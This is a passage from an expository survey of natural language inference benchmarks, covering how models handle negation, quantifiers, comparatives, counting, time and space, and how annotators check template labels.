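Some of these scores depend on very few templates. There are only two conditional templates, so each counts for half the score, and the 30-point gap between the models could come from just one of them. The quantifier score includes the "some" to "all" template, on which both models got 0%. Without it, RoBERTa's score would be about 73%. The Boolean scores are the most reliable, and RoBERTa's lead on them is small.

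In *Synthetic Dataset for Evaluating Complex Compositional Knowledge for Natural Language Inference*, Akoju, Vacareanu and colleagues (2023) tested somewhat newer models of the same kind. They made 1,304 pairs by inserting words such as "every", "some", "not" and "happy" into 15 existing pairs. The two best models had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy, out of 100) above 70 for adjectives and adverbs, above 65 for universal quantifiers such as "every", and around 60 for existential ones such as "some", but only 30 to 35 for negation. All 167 pairs with negation come from the same 15 sentences, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but that alone can't explain such a large drop.

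### Large language models and "not"

Negation still causes errors in much newer models, at least when they write an answer instead of choosing a label. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks. They looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation. For example, a model that answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should give a different answer to "What is *not* the capital of Spain?"

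Models often repeated their original answer when "not" was added. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. Among the open models, Gemma 3 27B did best with 62.6% and Llama 3.1 8B worst with 28.9%. A model was more likely to repeat its answer if it had been confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced the cause inside four of the open models, where "not" weakens the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthens others that favour a stock alternative, such as "Paris". If the original answer has strong enough support, the model still gives it.

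These numbers don't translate directly into NLI scores. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may well treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. In an NLI pair, "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is an ordinary sentence, and the pair has a definite label. Also, neither commercial model was its maker's strongest in late 2026.

The results of scope tests depend on how the model has to write its answer. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave models ten solved examples and then a sentence from a product review with its negation marked, such as "I do not call customer service often". The models had to identify the words that the negation applies to. Qwen3-4B, a small model, got 76.0% right when it copied out the words, 69.8% when it put brackets around them, and 32.6% when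 it gave only the last of them. When it had to mark every word in the sentence with a 0 or a 1, it got none right.

### Large language models and the other connectives

The broadest recent test of "and", "or" and "if" adds the word "probably". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, wrote 15 templates, generated 14,320 yes-or-no questions from them and ran 29 models. Five of their inference patterns are close relatives of the templates above:

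| Premises | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably, Savir and Ashwin will come. | Savir will probably come. | yes | 69.5% |
| Savir will probably come. Ashwin will probably come. | Both will probably come. | no | 42.8% |
| Savir will probably attend. | He will probably attend or give a talk. | yes | 57.4% |
| If Savir comes, Ashwin comes. Savir will probably come. | Ashwin will probably come. | yes | 69.5% |
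| If Savir comes, Ashwin comes. Ashwin probably won't come. | Savir probably won't come. | yes | 54.7% |

The second inference fails because each man can be likely to come without it being likely that both will. If each has a 60% chance of coming and they decide independently, the chance that both come is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

The averages include models as small as 270 million parameters, many of which simply preferred one answer. Qwen3 0.6B said "yes" to nearly everything and still got 54.8% right overall. To expose this, Hasan and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and report the worse of the two:

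$$\text{Floor} = \min(\text{Acc}_{\text{yes}}, \text{Acc}_{\text{no}})$$

A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of 0.5. Qwen3 0.6B's floor is 0.095. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. The highest were Gemma 4 31B (0.675) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.642), and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.570.

This is convincing for the small models, but the floor makes the strong ones look worse than they are. Half of the questions are negated, and for some of those the answer key is hard to defend. For example, one question gives the premise "Savir might be at the party" and asks whether it is *false* that he will probably be there. The answer in the key is "yes", but the premise leaves the matter open, so the NLI label would be neutral. This question belongs to the group of negated questions about invalid inferences, on which all nine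 models with a floor above 0.5 did worst. The main score also includes questions that begin "Does it not follow that". In ordinary English, "yes" is a natural answer to these if the conclusion does follow, but the key requires "no".

Hasan and colleagues tested this effect directly by changing "Is it incorrect that" to "Is it not correct that", which lowered Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 78.5% to 17.5%. They acknowledge that the second wording is ambiguous, and I expect many people would also give answers that the test counts as wrong.

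Without the negated questions, the strong models do much better. Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.7% of the valid inferences and rejected 98.0% of the invalid ones, and Opus 4.7 accepted 89.2% and rejected 87.0%. Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99.4% of the valid ones but rejected only 64.8% of the invalid ones. Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so these figures are for immediate answers.

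Small changes of wording still affected the results. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the first inference in the table 23% of the time when the question was about the first name and 66% when it was about the second. Sonnet 4.6 rejected the second inference in 96% of cases about two people at one party, but in only 56% of cases about one person who will probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. That drop may be partly justified, because if the presentation is at the event, anybody who gives it also attends, and the "invalid" conclusion is reasonable. The fillers have then changed the correct label, as the school and the house did in SpaceNLI.

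For plain conditionals, a negation in the rule can make a poor strategy look like a good one. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wason's selection task, a classic psychology puzzle in which a person picks the cards needed to check a rule. For "if *p* then *q*", these are the card where *p* is true and the card where *q* is false. In one reported setting, a model picked the card that breaks the second half of the rule in 10% of cases for "if *p* then *q*" and in 100% for "if *p* then not *q*". Its behaviour had hardly changed, since it picked the card showing *q* in 90% of cases for the first rule and 100% for the second, where that card is correct.

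*Position* (2025) argues that some models shouldn't be given such tests. It tested modus ponens and affirming the consequent on 13 open base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. It concludes that the models' valid and invalid inferences are both by-products of producing likely text, so neither is evidence about reasoning. The argument doesn't apply to chat models, which are trained to give correct answers.

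A model's score on "all" and "some" can depend on which logic is used to mark its answers. Modern logic drops the traditional assumption that the things a sentence mentions exist, so it rejects some traditional syllogisms. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) scores the same answers under both. In one English version of the test, Llama 3.3 70B got 98.6% by the traditional standard and 63.3% by the modern one, because it accepted nearly every syllogism, including 97% of those that modern logic rejects. Richardson and colleagues' monotonicity labels are based on the traditional assumption, so they would count the model's answers as correct on this point.

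## Templates for comparison, counting, time and space

Templates for comparison, counting, time and space need more hidden assumptions than templates about "all" and "some", which can need the assumption that, for instance, the dogs they mention exist. "Martin was born before Jill" follows from two birth years only if the years differ, and a list of somebody's children gives their number only if the list is complete. Tarunesh and colleagues wrote some of these assumptions into their test sentences only in the second of their two 2021 papers, LoNLI. It has 176 templates for the four abilities, nearly half of its total, compared with 66 in the first paper, *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT*.

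### Comparison

The comparative templates use short sentences about two or three people. Here are five from the first paper, with the accuracies of BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning on MultiNLI:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth is harsher than Caroline. | Caroline is harsher than Elizabeth. | contradiction | 85.3% | 100% |
| Emily is poor. Nancy is poorer. | Nancy is poorer than Emily. | entailment | 56.3% | 100% |
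| Anna is smart. Julia is smarter. | Anna is smarter than Julia. | contradiction | 45.9% | 88.9% |
| Among Dorothy, Peter and Laura the healthiest is Peter. | Dorothy is healthier than Laura. | neutral | 16.8% | 0% |
| Philip is more handsome than Frances. Philip is more handsome than Kevin. | Kevin is more handsome than Frances. | neutral | 0% | 0% |

RoBERTa could reverse a comparison and fill in the missing "than Emily", but neither model could identify when a premise gives too little information. For example, one template puts Philip ahead of both Frances and Kevin, which doesn't establish the order of those two. LoNLI also has the reverse case, in which Larry and Ralph are both gloomier than Kelly and the hypothesis is that Larry is the gloomiest of the three. DeBERTa, the strongest model in the LoNLI paper, got 0% on both templates.

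Tarunesh and colleagues also report that RoBERTa and DeBERTa had an accuracy below 20% on chains such as the one about Peter, Diane and George.

Formal semantics explains why a chain settles the matter and the Philip premise doesn't. Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki (2020), in *Logical Inferences with Comparatives and Generalized Quantifiers*, built a program that translates English comparatives into logic and passes them to a theorem prover. It reads tall(*x*, δ) as "*x* is at least as tall as the height δ", and translates "Ann is taller than Bob" as:

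$$\exists \delta\,(\text{tall}(\text{ann}, \delta) \wedge \neg\,\text{tall}(\text{bob}, \delta))$$

In words, there is some height that Ann reaches and Bob doesn't. The chain then works as follows:

1. Ann is taller than Bob, so she reaches some height δ₁ that Bob doesn't reach.
2. Bob is taller than Carl, so he reaches some height δ₂ that Carl doesn't reach.
3. Bob reaches δ₂ but not δ₁, so δ₂ is the lower of the two. Ann reaches δ₁ and therefore also δ₂, which Carl doesn't reach. So Ann is taller than Carl.

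The premises that Ann is taller than Bob and that Ann is taller than Carl do not determine how Bob's height compares with Carl's.

Step 3 assumes that both sentences use the same scale. This is safe for "taller" but less so for "better" or "more important". For example, Philip may be a better cook than Frances, and Frances a better singer than Kevin.

Haruta and colleagues' translation also handles details that template authors can easily get wrong. It translates "John is as tall as Bob" as "John is at least as tall as Bob", which leaves open whether John is taller. It treats "John is tall" as a comparison with an unstated standard, so "Bob is taller than John" doesn't entail that Bob is tall.

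On 105 problems about adjectives and comparatives, the program scored 77% and a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 55%. Always guessing the most common label gave 48%. Haruta and colleagues wrote most of these problems, which may favour their program. But BERT also did poorly on the 31 comparative problems in FraCaS, scoring 58% against a guessing baseline of 61%. In one FraCaS problem that BERT missed, Mickey is a small animal, Dumbo is a large animal, and the question is whether Mickey is larger than Dumbo.

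*Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025) builds templates from the comparatives in JSeM, a Japanese collection of inference problems, by replacing adjectives, verbs, numerals and nouns with slots. The templates fall into ten categories, including superlatives, numerical comparisons and presuppositions. Translating LoNLI's templates would miss some of these. For example, the Japanese phrase *izyoo-ni* makes "X is more A than Y" presuppose, and therefore entail, that Y is A. The ordinary English comparative doesn't presuppose this.

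### Comparisons that a bag of words cannot solve

Comparisons are also useful for testing whether a model takes word order into account. A *bag-of-words* model represents a sentence by the average of its words' vectors, so it gives "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman" the same representation. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, generated 14,670 pairs of each of three types. The premise always has the form "Ann is more cheerful than Bob", with different fillers:

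| Type | Entailed hypothesis | Contradictory hypothesis | Bag of words | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | Ann is more cheerful than Bob | Bob is more cheerful than Ann | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| More and less | Bob is less cheerful than Ann | Ann is less cheerful than Bob | 30.2% | 50.4% |
| Not | Bob is not more cheerful than Ann | Ann is not more cheerful than Bob | 49.0% | 45.2% |

The two hypotheses in each row consist of the same words, so a bag-of-words model must give them the same label and can't get more than half of the pairs right. InferSent processes the words in order and scored 84.8% on SNLI, but it did little better here.

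SNLI's statistics explain much of this. Dasgupta and colleagues ranked its pairs by how many words the two sentences share, and found that only 8.5% of the top 1,000 were contradictions. InferSent labelled most pairs whose sentences used the same words as entailments. Among SNLI pairs that contain antonyms, 61.2% are contradictions, and InferSent tended to predict contradiction when one sentence had "more" and the other "less".

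Dasgupta and colleagues then trained InferSent from scratch on SNLI together with 40,000 of their comparisons. It got almost every unseen comparison right and still scored 85.0% on SNLI. The network could represent who was more cheerful than whom, but little in SNLI had required it to learn this.

The unseen comparisons used the same patterns with new fillers, so the result doesn't show that InferSent learned comparison in general. In LoNLI, Tarunesh and colleagues trained their MultiNLI models further on Salvatore and colleagues' pairs, some of which use "is taller than". Accuracy on LoNLI's comparative templates then fell by 2.3 points for BERT and 11.9 points for RoBERTa.

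### Counting

The counting templates list a parent's children and state a number in the hypothesis. The label depends on whether the list is complete and on how the hypothesis words the number:

| Hypothesis | "Martin is the child of Susan. Jill is the child of Susan." | "Martin and Jill are the only children of Susan." |
|---|---|---|
| Susan has at least 2 children. | entailment | entailment |
| Susan has exactly 2 children. | neutral | entailment |
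| Susan has exactly 1 child. | contradiction | contradiction |
| Susan has exactly 3 children. | neutral | contradiction |

Without "only", Susan may have a third child whom the premise doesn't mention.

In their first paper, Tarunesh and colleagues paired a premise listing five people as "the only children of Mark" with the hypothesis "Mark has 5 children". LoNLI adds "exactly" to such hypotheses, as in "Stephen has exactly 3 children". The entailment already held without this word, but the contradiction was open to dispute, because "has 3 children" can mean "has at least 3 children", which is true of a father of five. Where the premise names the children one at a time, LoNLI similarly changes "3 children" to "only 3 children" in the contradictory hypothesis.

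This is the same ambiguity as in "some" and "all", since a speaker who says "three" usually suggests "no more than three". LoNLI uses it deliberately in its implicature examples. In one, Donald asks Chris for 200 dollars and Chris has 90. The hypothesis that Chris didn't have 200 follows only if "90" means no more than 90. Some numerical problems avoid the ambiguity. In a FraCaS problem that Haruta and colleagues' program solves, one company won more orders than another, which won ten, so the first won at least eleven whether "ten" means exactly ten or at least ten.

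Here are LoNLI's results for a parent with four children:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names each child in a separate sentence | at least 4 children | entailment | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Names each child in a separate sentence | only 3 children (or fewer) | contradiction | 16.7% | 49.9% | 73.2% |
| Lists "the only children" | exactly 4 children | entailment | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
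| Lists "the only children" | exactly some other number | contradiction | 18.3% | 59.6% | 90.9% |

Tarunesh and colleagues conclude from the other rows that RoBERTa and DeBERTa may not know how to count and may rely on spurious correlations, although the first row alone suggests that both can count to four. DeBERTa's scores on "exactly" fit a model that mostly answered "contradiction" regardless of the number. The 100% in the first row would be stronger evidence of counting if the models also scored well on a template with "at least 5 children", whose label is neutral.

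LoNLI's main table also wrongly labels "Susan has at least 2 children" a contradiction after a premise that names two of her children, while the appendix correctly labels the version with four children an entailment.

All the models did poorly on addition and subtraction, often favouring one label. These templates also assume that nothing else changes. For example, in EQUATE's pet-snake problem, Gary has 18 dollars left only if he bought nothing else.

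### Time

LoNLI's temporal templates cover clock times, months, years, the order of events, and words such as "before", "after" and "until". Templates that compare clock times have to put them on the same day, because 8 a.m. on one day can come after 2 p.m. on another. Months have to be in the same year for the same reason.

Birth years need only be different. The template makes the second year earlier than the first, as in "Andrea was born in 2001 and Ruth was born in 2000". LoNLI then states that Ruth is the older one in three ways:

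| Hypothesis | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth was born before Andrea. | 6.5% | 93.0% | 43.2% |
| Ruth was born earlier than Andrea. | 92.3% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Ruth is elder than Andrea. | 84.9% | 85.4% | 92.2% |

All three hypotheses need the same comparison of two years, so BERT's rise from 6.5% to 92.3% must come from the wording. Even RoBERTa's steadier scores are weak evidence, since in the first paper it got none of the contradictory birth-year pairs right. ("Elder than" is also unusual English for "older than", which may have cost the models some accuracy.)

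RoBERTa did better with the order of two events. Given premises like "Karen has lunch followed by a history class", it accepted the true order, that the class is after lunch, in 88.6% of cases and rejected false orders in 96.0%. The corresponding figures for BERT were 50.0% and 64.2%.

Tarunesh and colleagues also changed the wording of the examples with three events. In the first paper, Barbara has a history class, then a mathematics class, then a seminar, and the hypothesis is that the history class "is the first event". But the premise doesn't rule out an earlier event, such as breakfast. LoNLI uses three classes and the hypothesis "Latin class is the first class among the three", which can only refer to the classes listed.

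BERT and RoBERTa scored 0% on this template and on the matching one about the last class. The paper's text says that all models fail here, but its table shows DeBERTa scoring 83.9% for the first class and 98.5% for the last. The gap between models was smaller on two events. One reason it is wider here may be that "first" and "last" appear in neither premise, so a model has to connect them with the order of the list.

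### Space: turns and distances

One group of spatial templates has a person face a compass direction and then turn. If north, east, south and west are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a turn to the right, back or left counts as 1, 2 or 3, the answer is:

$$\text{new direction} = (\text{old direction} + \text{turn}) \bmod 4$$

If directions are numbered clockwise from north (0), Michael faces east (1) and turns towards his back (2), so he now faces west (3). The label assumes that a turn to the left or right is a quarter turn. BERT and RoBERTa got 0% on the entailments. RoBERTa got 0.4% on the contradictions, such as Jane still facing north after turning round. "Neutral" is the only answer that is wrong for both templates, so RoBERTa must have answered "neutral" nearly every time.

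The distance templates show best why wording matters. A hypothesis in the first paper is "San Diego is nearer to Sacramento than Boston", after a premise that puts San Diego 82 miles from Sacramento and 27 miles from Boston. It has two readings:

- San Diego is nearer to Sacramento than it is to Boston. This is false, because 82 is more than 27, so the label is contradiction.
- San Diego is nearer to Sacramento than Boston is. This depends on the distance from Boston to Sacramento. On a flat map, that distance could be anything from 82 − 27 = 55 miles to 82 + 27 = 109 miles, so the label is neutral.

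LoNLI writes the comparison out in full, as in "Manchester is nearer to Kansas than Manchester is to Pittsburg", which leaves only the first reading. The models still did poorly with this clearer wording. RoBERTa got 0% of the contradictions right, down from 49.7% in the first paper, and DeBERTa got 19.0%. The earlier template used both "nearer" and "farther", but the later one uses only "nearer", so RoBERTa's earlier score may have come from getting only one of the two words right.

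Another LoNLI template has the premise that city B lies between cities A and C, and the hypothesis that C is nearer to B than to A. No model scored above 1% on it. The label, entailment, is correct if the three cities lie on a line, but it may be wrong if B is well off the direct route, where people also use "between". The low scores are therefore weaker evidence of poor spatial reasoning than they seem.

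### SpaceNLI's four classes

SpaceNLI covers a wider range of spatial language. Abzianidze and colleagues sort its 160 patterns into four classes according to the kind of expression that decides the label:

| Class | Patterns | What the label depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument orientation | 42 | which person or thing the place phrase describes | "Mary has taken the cup out of the cabinet" contradicts "The cup is in the cabinet". |
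| Directional | 48 | a movement or path | "John drove through the tunnel" entails "John was in the tunnel". |
| Projective | 34 | a direction, such as behind or above | If the bucket and the pencil are both above the bowl, it is neutral whether the bucket is below the pencil. |
| Non-projective | 36 | location, order or distance, without a direction | "The house is far from the school" entails "The school is far from the house". |

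The bucket example has the same structure as the one with Larry, Ralph and Kelly, but uses "above" instead of "gloomier". Both relate two items to a third without determining how those two relate to each other.

Projective expressions need a *frame of reference*, a way of deciding which side counts as the front, back, left or right. To know where Mary is when she is "behind the house", the listener must know both where the house is and which side is its back. A front door usually makes this clear, but a tree has no front, so "behind the tree" normally means on the far side from the viewer. Two people on opposite sides of a tree would then disagree about what is behind it.

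Some SpaceNLI patterns state the viewpoint because left and right depend on it. In one, the premise puts the trash can to the right of the tree "from John", and the hypothesis swaps the two objects but keeps the viewpoint, so the label is contradiction. If the hypothesis didn't mention John, it could be true from the other side of the tree. LoNLI's templates on left and right also need the premise and hypothesis to share a viewpoint.

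Abzianidze and colleagues tested seven models that averaged over 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI. Their accuracy on SpaceNLI ranged from 54.1% to 66.5%. Argument orientation was the easiest class, probably because it mainly requires identifying which noun a phrase such as "in the garden" belongs to. Directional patterns came next, then projective ones, and non-projective patterns were the hardest.

The main reason was "between", which appears in nearly half of the non-projective problems. The models averaged 41.6% on the problems with "between" and 54.1% on the other non-projective problems. In one of the patterns, the cat is between the house and the fence, and between the fence and the tree. The hypothesis that the cat is between the house and the tree is a contradiction. If the objects are in a line, the fence is on one side of the cat, so the house and the tree must both be on the other.

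"Between" may not be the only cause. Non-projective problems also have the largest share of neutral labels (41.7%) and most of the problems with several premises. When Abzianidze and colleagues analysed one RoBERTa model pattern by pattern, most of the patterns that were hard for it were neutral. A fairer test of "between" would compare it with another preposition in problems with the same label and number of premises.

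### The 2021 scores and newer tests

Here are the average accuracies from both of Tarunesh and colleagues' papers:

| Capability | Templates, first paper | BERT | RoBERTa | Templates, LoNLI | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | 22 | 64% | 68% | 54 | 47% | 61% |
| Numerical | 12 | 31% | 53% | 32 | 21% | 70% |
| Temporal | 24 | 47% | 61% | 60 | 44% | 74% |
| Spatial | 8 | 53% | 36% | 30 | 52% | 54% |

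Both papers used a BERT model that scored 84.5% on MultiNLI, so its drop from 64% to 47% on comparison must come mostly from the choice of templates. BERT's odd lead over RoBERTa on space also depended on the templates. The first paper had eight spatial templates, each worth 12.5 points. In LoNLI, which had 30, RoBERTa scored 54% and BERT 52%.

These figures are now history, and the newer tests go well beyond LoNLI's simple sentences. *QSTRBench* (2026) tests 32 language models, from large commercial ones to small open ones, on three *calculi* for time and six for space. A calculus here is a fixed list of relations with rules for combining them. The simplest one for time has three relations between moments, and this table gives the relation between A and C that follows from the other two:

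| | B is before C | B is at the same time as C | B is after C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is before B | before | before | any of the three |
| A is at the same time as B | before | at the same time | after |
| A is after B | any of the three | after | after |

The cells with a single answer include the chains, while "any of the three" means there is too little information to decide. A program can turn each cell into a question with a known answer, so no author has to think of the neutral cases. Larger calculi have many more cells. For example, Allen's interval algebra, which describes periods instead of moments, has 13 relations, such as "during" and "overlaps", and so 169 cells.

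*SpatialText* (2026) tests spatial understanding from written descriptions alone. The models it names, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, are small. The DeepSeek model reasons step by step on its own, and the prompt tells the other two to do so and to build a mental map of the scene before answering. BERT and RoBERTa output a label directly. A better score on left and right would therefore reflect both a better model and the chance to reason before answering. Separating the two effects would require testing the same model with and without the reasoning.

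Some of the earlier failures had disappeared by the end of 2021. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 0% on reversed comparisons, while RoBERTa scored 100%. RoBERTa failed the templates about the first and last of three classes, but DeBERTa solved them. DeBERTa still failed to answer "neutral" when the premise gave too little information, scoring between 0% and 4% on the comparative templates of this type.

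The best current language models probably no longer have that problem in such a simple form. In Hasan, Greff and Grissom's test of inferences with "probably", Gemma 4 31B and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected most of the invalid inferences when the questions contained no negation. The test asks yes-or-no questions about a different topic, so it is only indirect evidence of how models handle comparisons such as who is taller than whom. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted about a third of the invalid inferences, so some strong models still accept plausible conclusions that don't follow.

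## How people check the labels

In the counting templates, an author can easily miss that a label assumes a list of somebody's children is complete, and the program then copies the mistake into all 1,000 instances. To catch such mistakes, authors ask other people to label a sample. For LoNLI, Tarunesh and colleagues drew five random instances from each of the 363 templates and had two annotators label all 1,815 independently. Both annotators were proficient in English and had labelled language data before. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.81, which Tarunesh and colleagues call very high agreement.

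### What a kappa of 0.81 means

Two people who assign labels at random will still agree on some pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the two people agree. $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each used the labels as often as they really did but handed them out at random. Suppose annotators A and B label 100 pairs like this:

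| | B: entailment | B: neutral | B: contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: entailment | 40 | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| A: neutral | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| A: contradiction | 0 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 15 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 10 + 38 = 88 pairs, so $p_o$ is 0.88. They would agree by chance on 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.385 of the pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385) = 0.80. LoNLI's annotators probably disagreed at a similar rate, on around 200 of their 1,815 pairs.

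The formula for kappa doesn't involve the gold label. If both annotators call a pair a contradiction and the template's label is neutral, that still counts as agreement. Tarunesh and colleagues do compare people with the gold label for 16 example templates, giving the annotators' most common label and its share, presumably out of the template's ten labels. The annotators were unanimous on 13 templates. The share was 0.8 for two others, the one about Ricardo and Angelique's jobs and the one that requires knowing that Lahore is in Pakistan. The annotators split evenly on the last, which is about toothpaste.

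### What five instances can catch

If a share *f* of a template's instances is faulty, the chance that a random sample of five contains none of them is about

$$(1 - f)^5$$

| Faulty instances in the template | Chance that all five sampled instances are fine |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% |

Checking five instances is plenty to catch a template whose label is always wrong, which is the most damaging fault. One such template adds 1,000 mislabeled items. These are only 0.3% of LoNLI, but they would make up a third of the score for relational reasoning, which has three templates.

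The sample can contain a faulty instance that nobody acts on. In the copy of LoNLI's released data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, the pair "Carol may call" and "Carol will call" is labelled a contradiction. That label looks wrong whatever words fill the template. "May" suggests that the speaker isn't sure, and Carol could still call, so the pair should be neutral.

When a fault affects only some of a template's instances, it usually comes from the fillers, and checking five instances will often miss it. In one coreference instance from the same data, Charlie and Leslie are friends, "he" is a mechanic and "she" is a photographer. The gold label assumes that Leslie is the woman, but the name is ambiguous. In another instance, Jimmy will buy the glass if no one buys it, and Jim bought it. The label is correct only if Jim and Jimmy are different people. Some comparative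 templates also omit "more" before adjectives that need it, as in "Evelyn is powerful than Patrick but not Larry", which is in the Hugging Face copy too.

A sample would need 29 instances per template to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty instance when 10% of the template's instances are faulty. For LoNLI, that means 10,527 pairs for each annotator. Reading through the word lists takes much less work, and an author who looks at the list of women's names with this template in mind has a good chance of noticing Leslie.

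### The label for Susan's children

The LoNLI paper's main table gives the wrong label to "Susan has at least 2 children", but this is a misprint that does not appear in the test set. The same error in the test set would make 1,000 items wrong. Readers can check the labels in Microsoft's *LoNLI v1.0*, the official release, which has one file for each template and a label for every instance. In the Hugging Face copy, the template with this wording is labeled entailment. A different template, in which a parent of two "has only 1 children", is labeled contradiction.

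The misprint probably came from an earlier draft of the table. The first paper by Tarunesh and colleagues has a row with the same kind of premise, where the hypothesis gives fewer children than the premise names and is reasonably labelled a contradiction. Somebody seems to have replaced the hypothesis without changing the label.

The human labels in that row may be old as well. According to the LoNLI table, the annotators unanimously chose contradiction, which is hard to believe for "at least 2" but natural for the earlier wording. Both papers also report a kappa of 0.81, though one check covered 970 pairs and the other 1,815. This could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the published agreement describes the first version of the set better than the final one.

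### Removing the problems people disagree about

Abzianidze and colleagues used their checks on SpaceNLI to remove problems. Three annotators first judged 162 hand-written problems on a five-point scale, from "definitely false" through "unknown" to "definitely true". They could also mark a problem as too difficult or nonsensical.

Abzianidze and colleagues then had to convert the five-point scale into three labels. People use such scales differently, and one annotator may choose "most likely false" for what another would call unknown. For each annotator, the team therefore picked the conversion that gave the highest agreement with the others. The average kappa was 0.71, which this procedure somewhat inflates. Only 111 of the 162 problems had a label that most annotators shared, and the team discarded the rest.

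The team then wrote or revised 63 problems, turned each into a pattern and generated three instances from it. All three annotators gave the intended label to 79% of these instances. After the team removed the patterns with low agreement, the figure rose to 97%. This second figure is probably a little too high, because the team used the same instances to select the patterns and to measure agreement. Some weak patterns will have survived because their three instances happened to be good.

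This is still a stricter check than LoNLI's, because it compares people's answers with the intended label, requires all three to agree, and has consequences for the patterns that fail. It is weaker at catching occasional bad fillers, since a fault in 10% of a pattern's instances has a 73% chance of not appearing in a sample of three. SpaceNLI's restrictions on which nouns can fill a slot should make such fillers rarer.

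Some disputed problems are carelessly written, but others are disputed because people understand a word differently. Removing all of them leaves a test set that covers only the spatial language on which people already agree.

### When a rule overrules people

Richardson and colleagues want some test items to be hard even for people, and keeping only the pairs that people label correctly would remove those items. For example, their premise about black mammals and five dancing stallions takes three steps to work through, and a hurried annotator could easily answer "neutral". They think the formal semantics should determine the label, rather than annotators' answers.

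This argument works well for long sentences, where people accept a meaning but make slips in applying it, and less well when they don't accept the meaning. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from a formula, but somebody still has to decide whether the formula means the same as the English sentence, and people are the best judges of that.

The two methods can be combined. Annotators could label the shortest instances of each rule, where mistakes are unlikely, and the rule could then label the longer ones. If annotators and the rule disagree on a sentence as short as "every dog danced", the problem is in the translation and will also affect longer sentences.

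HANS avoids part of the problem by using one label for both neutral and contradiction. This makes labelling errors less likely, but testers can't see whether a model distinguishes hypotheses that the premise leaves open from those it contradicts.

### Two readings under one set of labels

LoNLI's most serious labelling problem is one that more careful annotation would not fix, namely the templates that occur under both a logical and a conversational label. The released data contains the two pairs described earlier and a third, in the second row here:

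| Premise | Hypothesis | Label under a logical heading | Label under implicature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the light bulbs are white. | All of the light bulbs are white. | neutral | contradiction |
| All of the notebooks are purple. | Some of the notebooks are purple. | entailment | contradiction |
| A cup and a snack lie on the table. Jim asked for the cup. | Jim also asked for the snack. | neutral | contradiction |

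The Hugging Face copy has both versions of the first row on a single page, and Hugging Face also has both versions of the third. The second row is the most extreme because its labels are opposites. If all the notebooks are purple, then logically some are, but in conversation "some" implies "not all", which contradicts the premise. Such pairs limit how accurate any consistent model can be.

LoNLI also uses the conversational reading outside the implicature heading. In one conditional template, the premise is that Peter will get the scholarship if he passes all his subjects, and that he failed music. LoNLI labels the hypothesis "Peter did not get the scholarship" as entailment, while the semantic fragments label this kind of pair, where the antecedent is denied, as neutral. LoNLI reads "if" as people usually do but, under the quantifier heading, reads "some" as logicians do, although both headings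 belong to its logical group. A model therefore loses points whether it reads both words logically or both conversationally.

Kappa can't reveal this kind of conflict. Tarunesh and colleagues report that their annotators unanimously inferred "not all of the banknotes are crimson" from "some of the banknotes are crimson". Readers who make that inference should also judge that "some" contradicts "all", and so reject the neutral label in the first row. If both annotators rejected it, their agreement raised kappa.

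In the toothpaste template, the premise is that toothpaste and eyeliner are on the table and Jane asks for the eyeliner. The hypothesis is that she did not ask for the toothpaste. Half of the human labels were neutral and half were entailment. Since the instances differ only in the objects, the most likely explanation is that one annotator always used the logical reading (neutral) and the other always used the conversational one (entailment). The released data still includes the template, with the label entailment.

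The same question arises with numbers, and linguists haven't settled it. LoNLI puts the inference from "Laura has 5 players" to "no more than 5" under implicature. Some semanticists argue that the upper limit is part of what a number word means. They point out that young children apply such limits before they reliably infer "not all" from "some". If these semanticists are right, this template belongs under the numerical heading.

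### More people or more instances

Annotators can disagree for reasons other than random error. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* sorts disagreements by their cause. Templated sentences leave less unstated than photo captions do, but annotators can still disagree about what "some" means.

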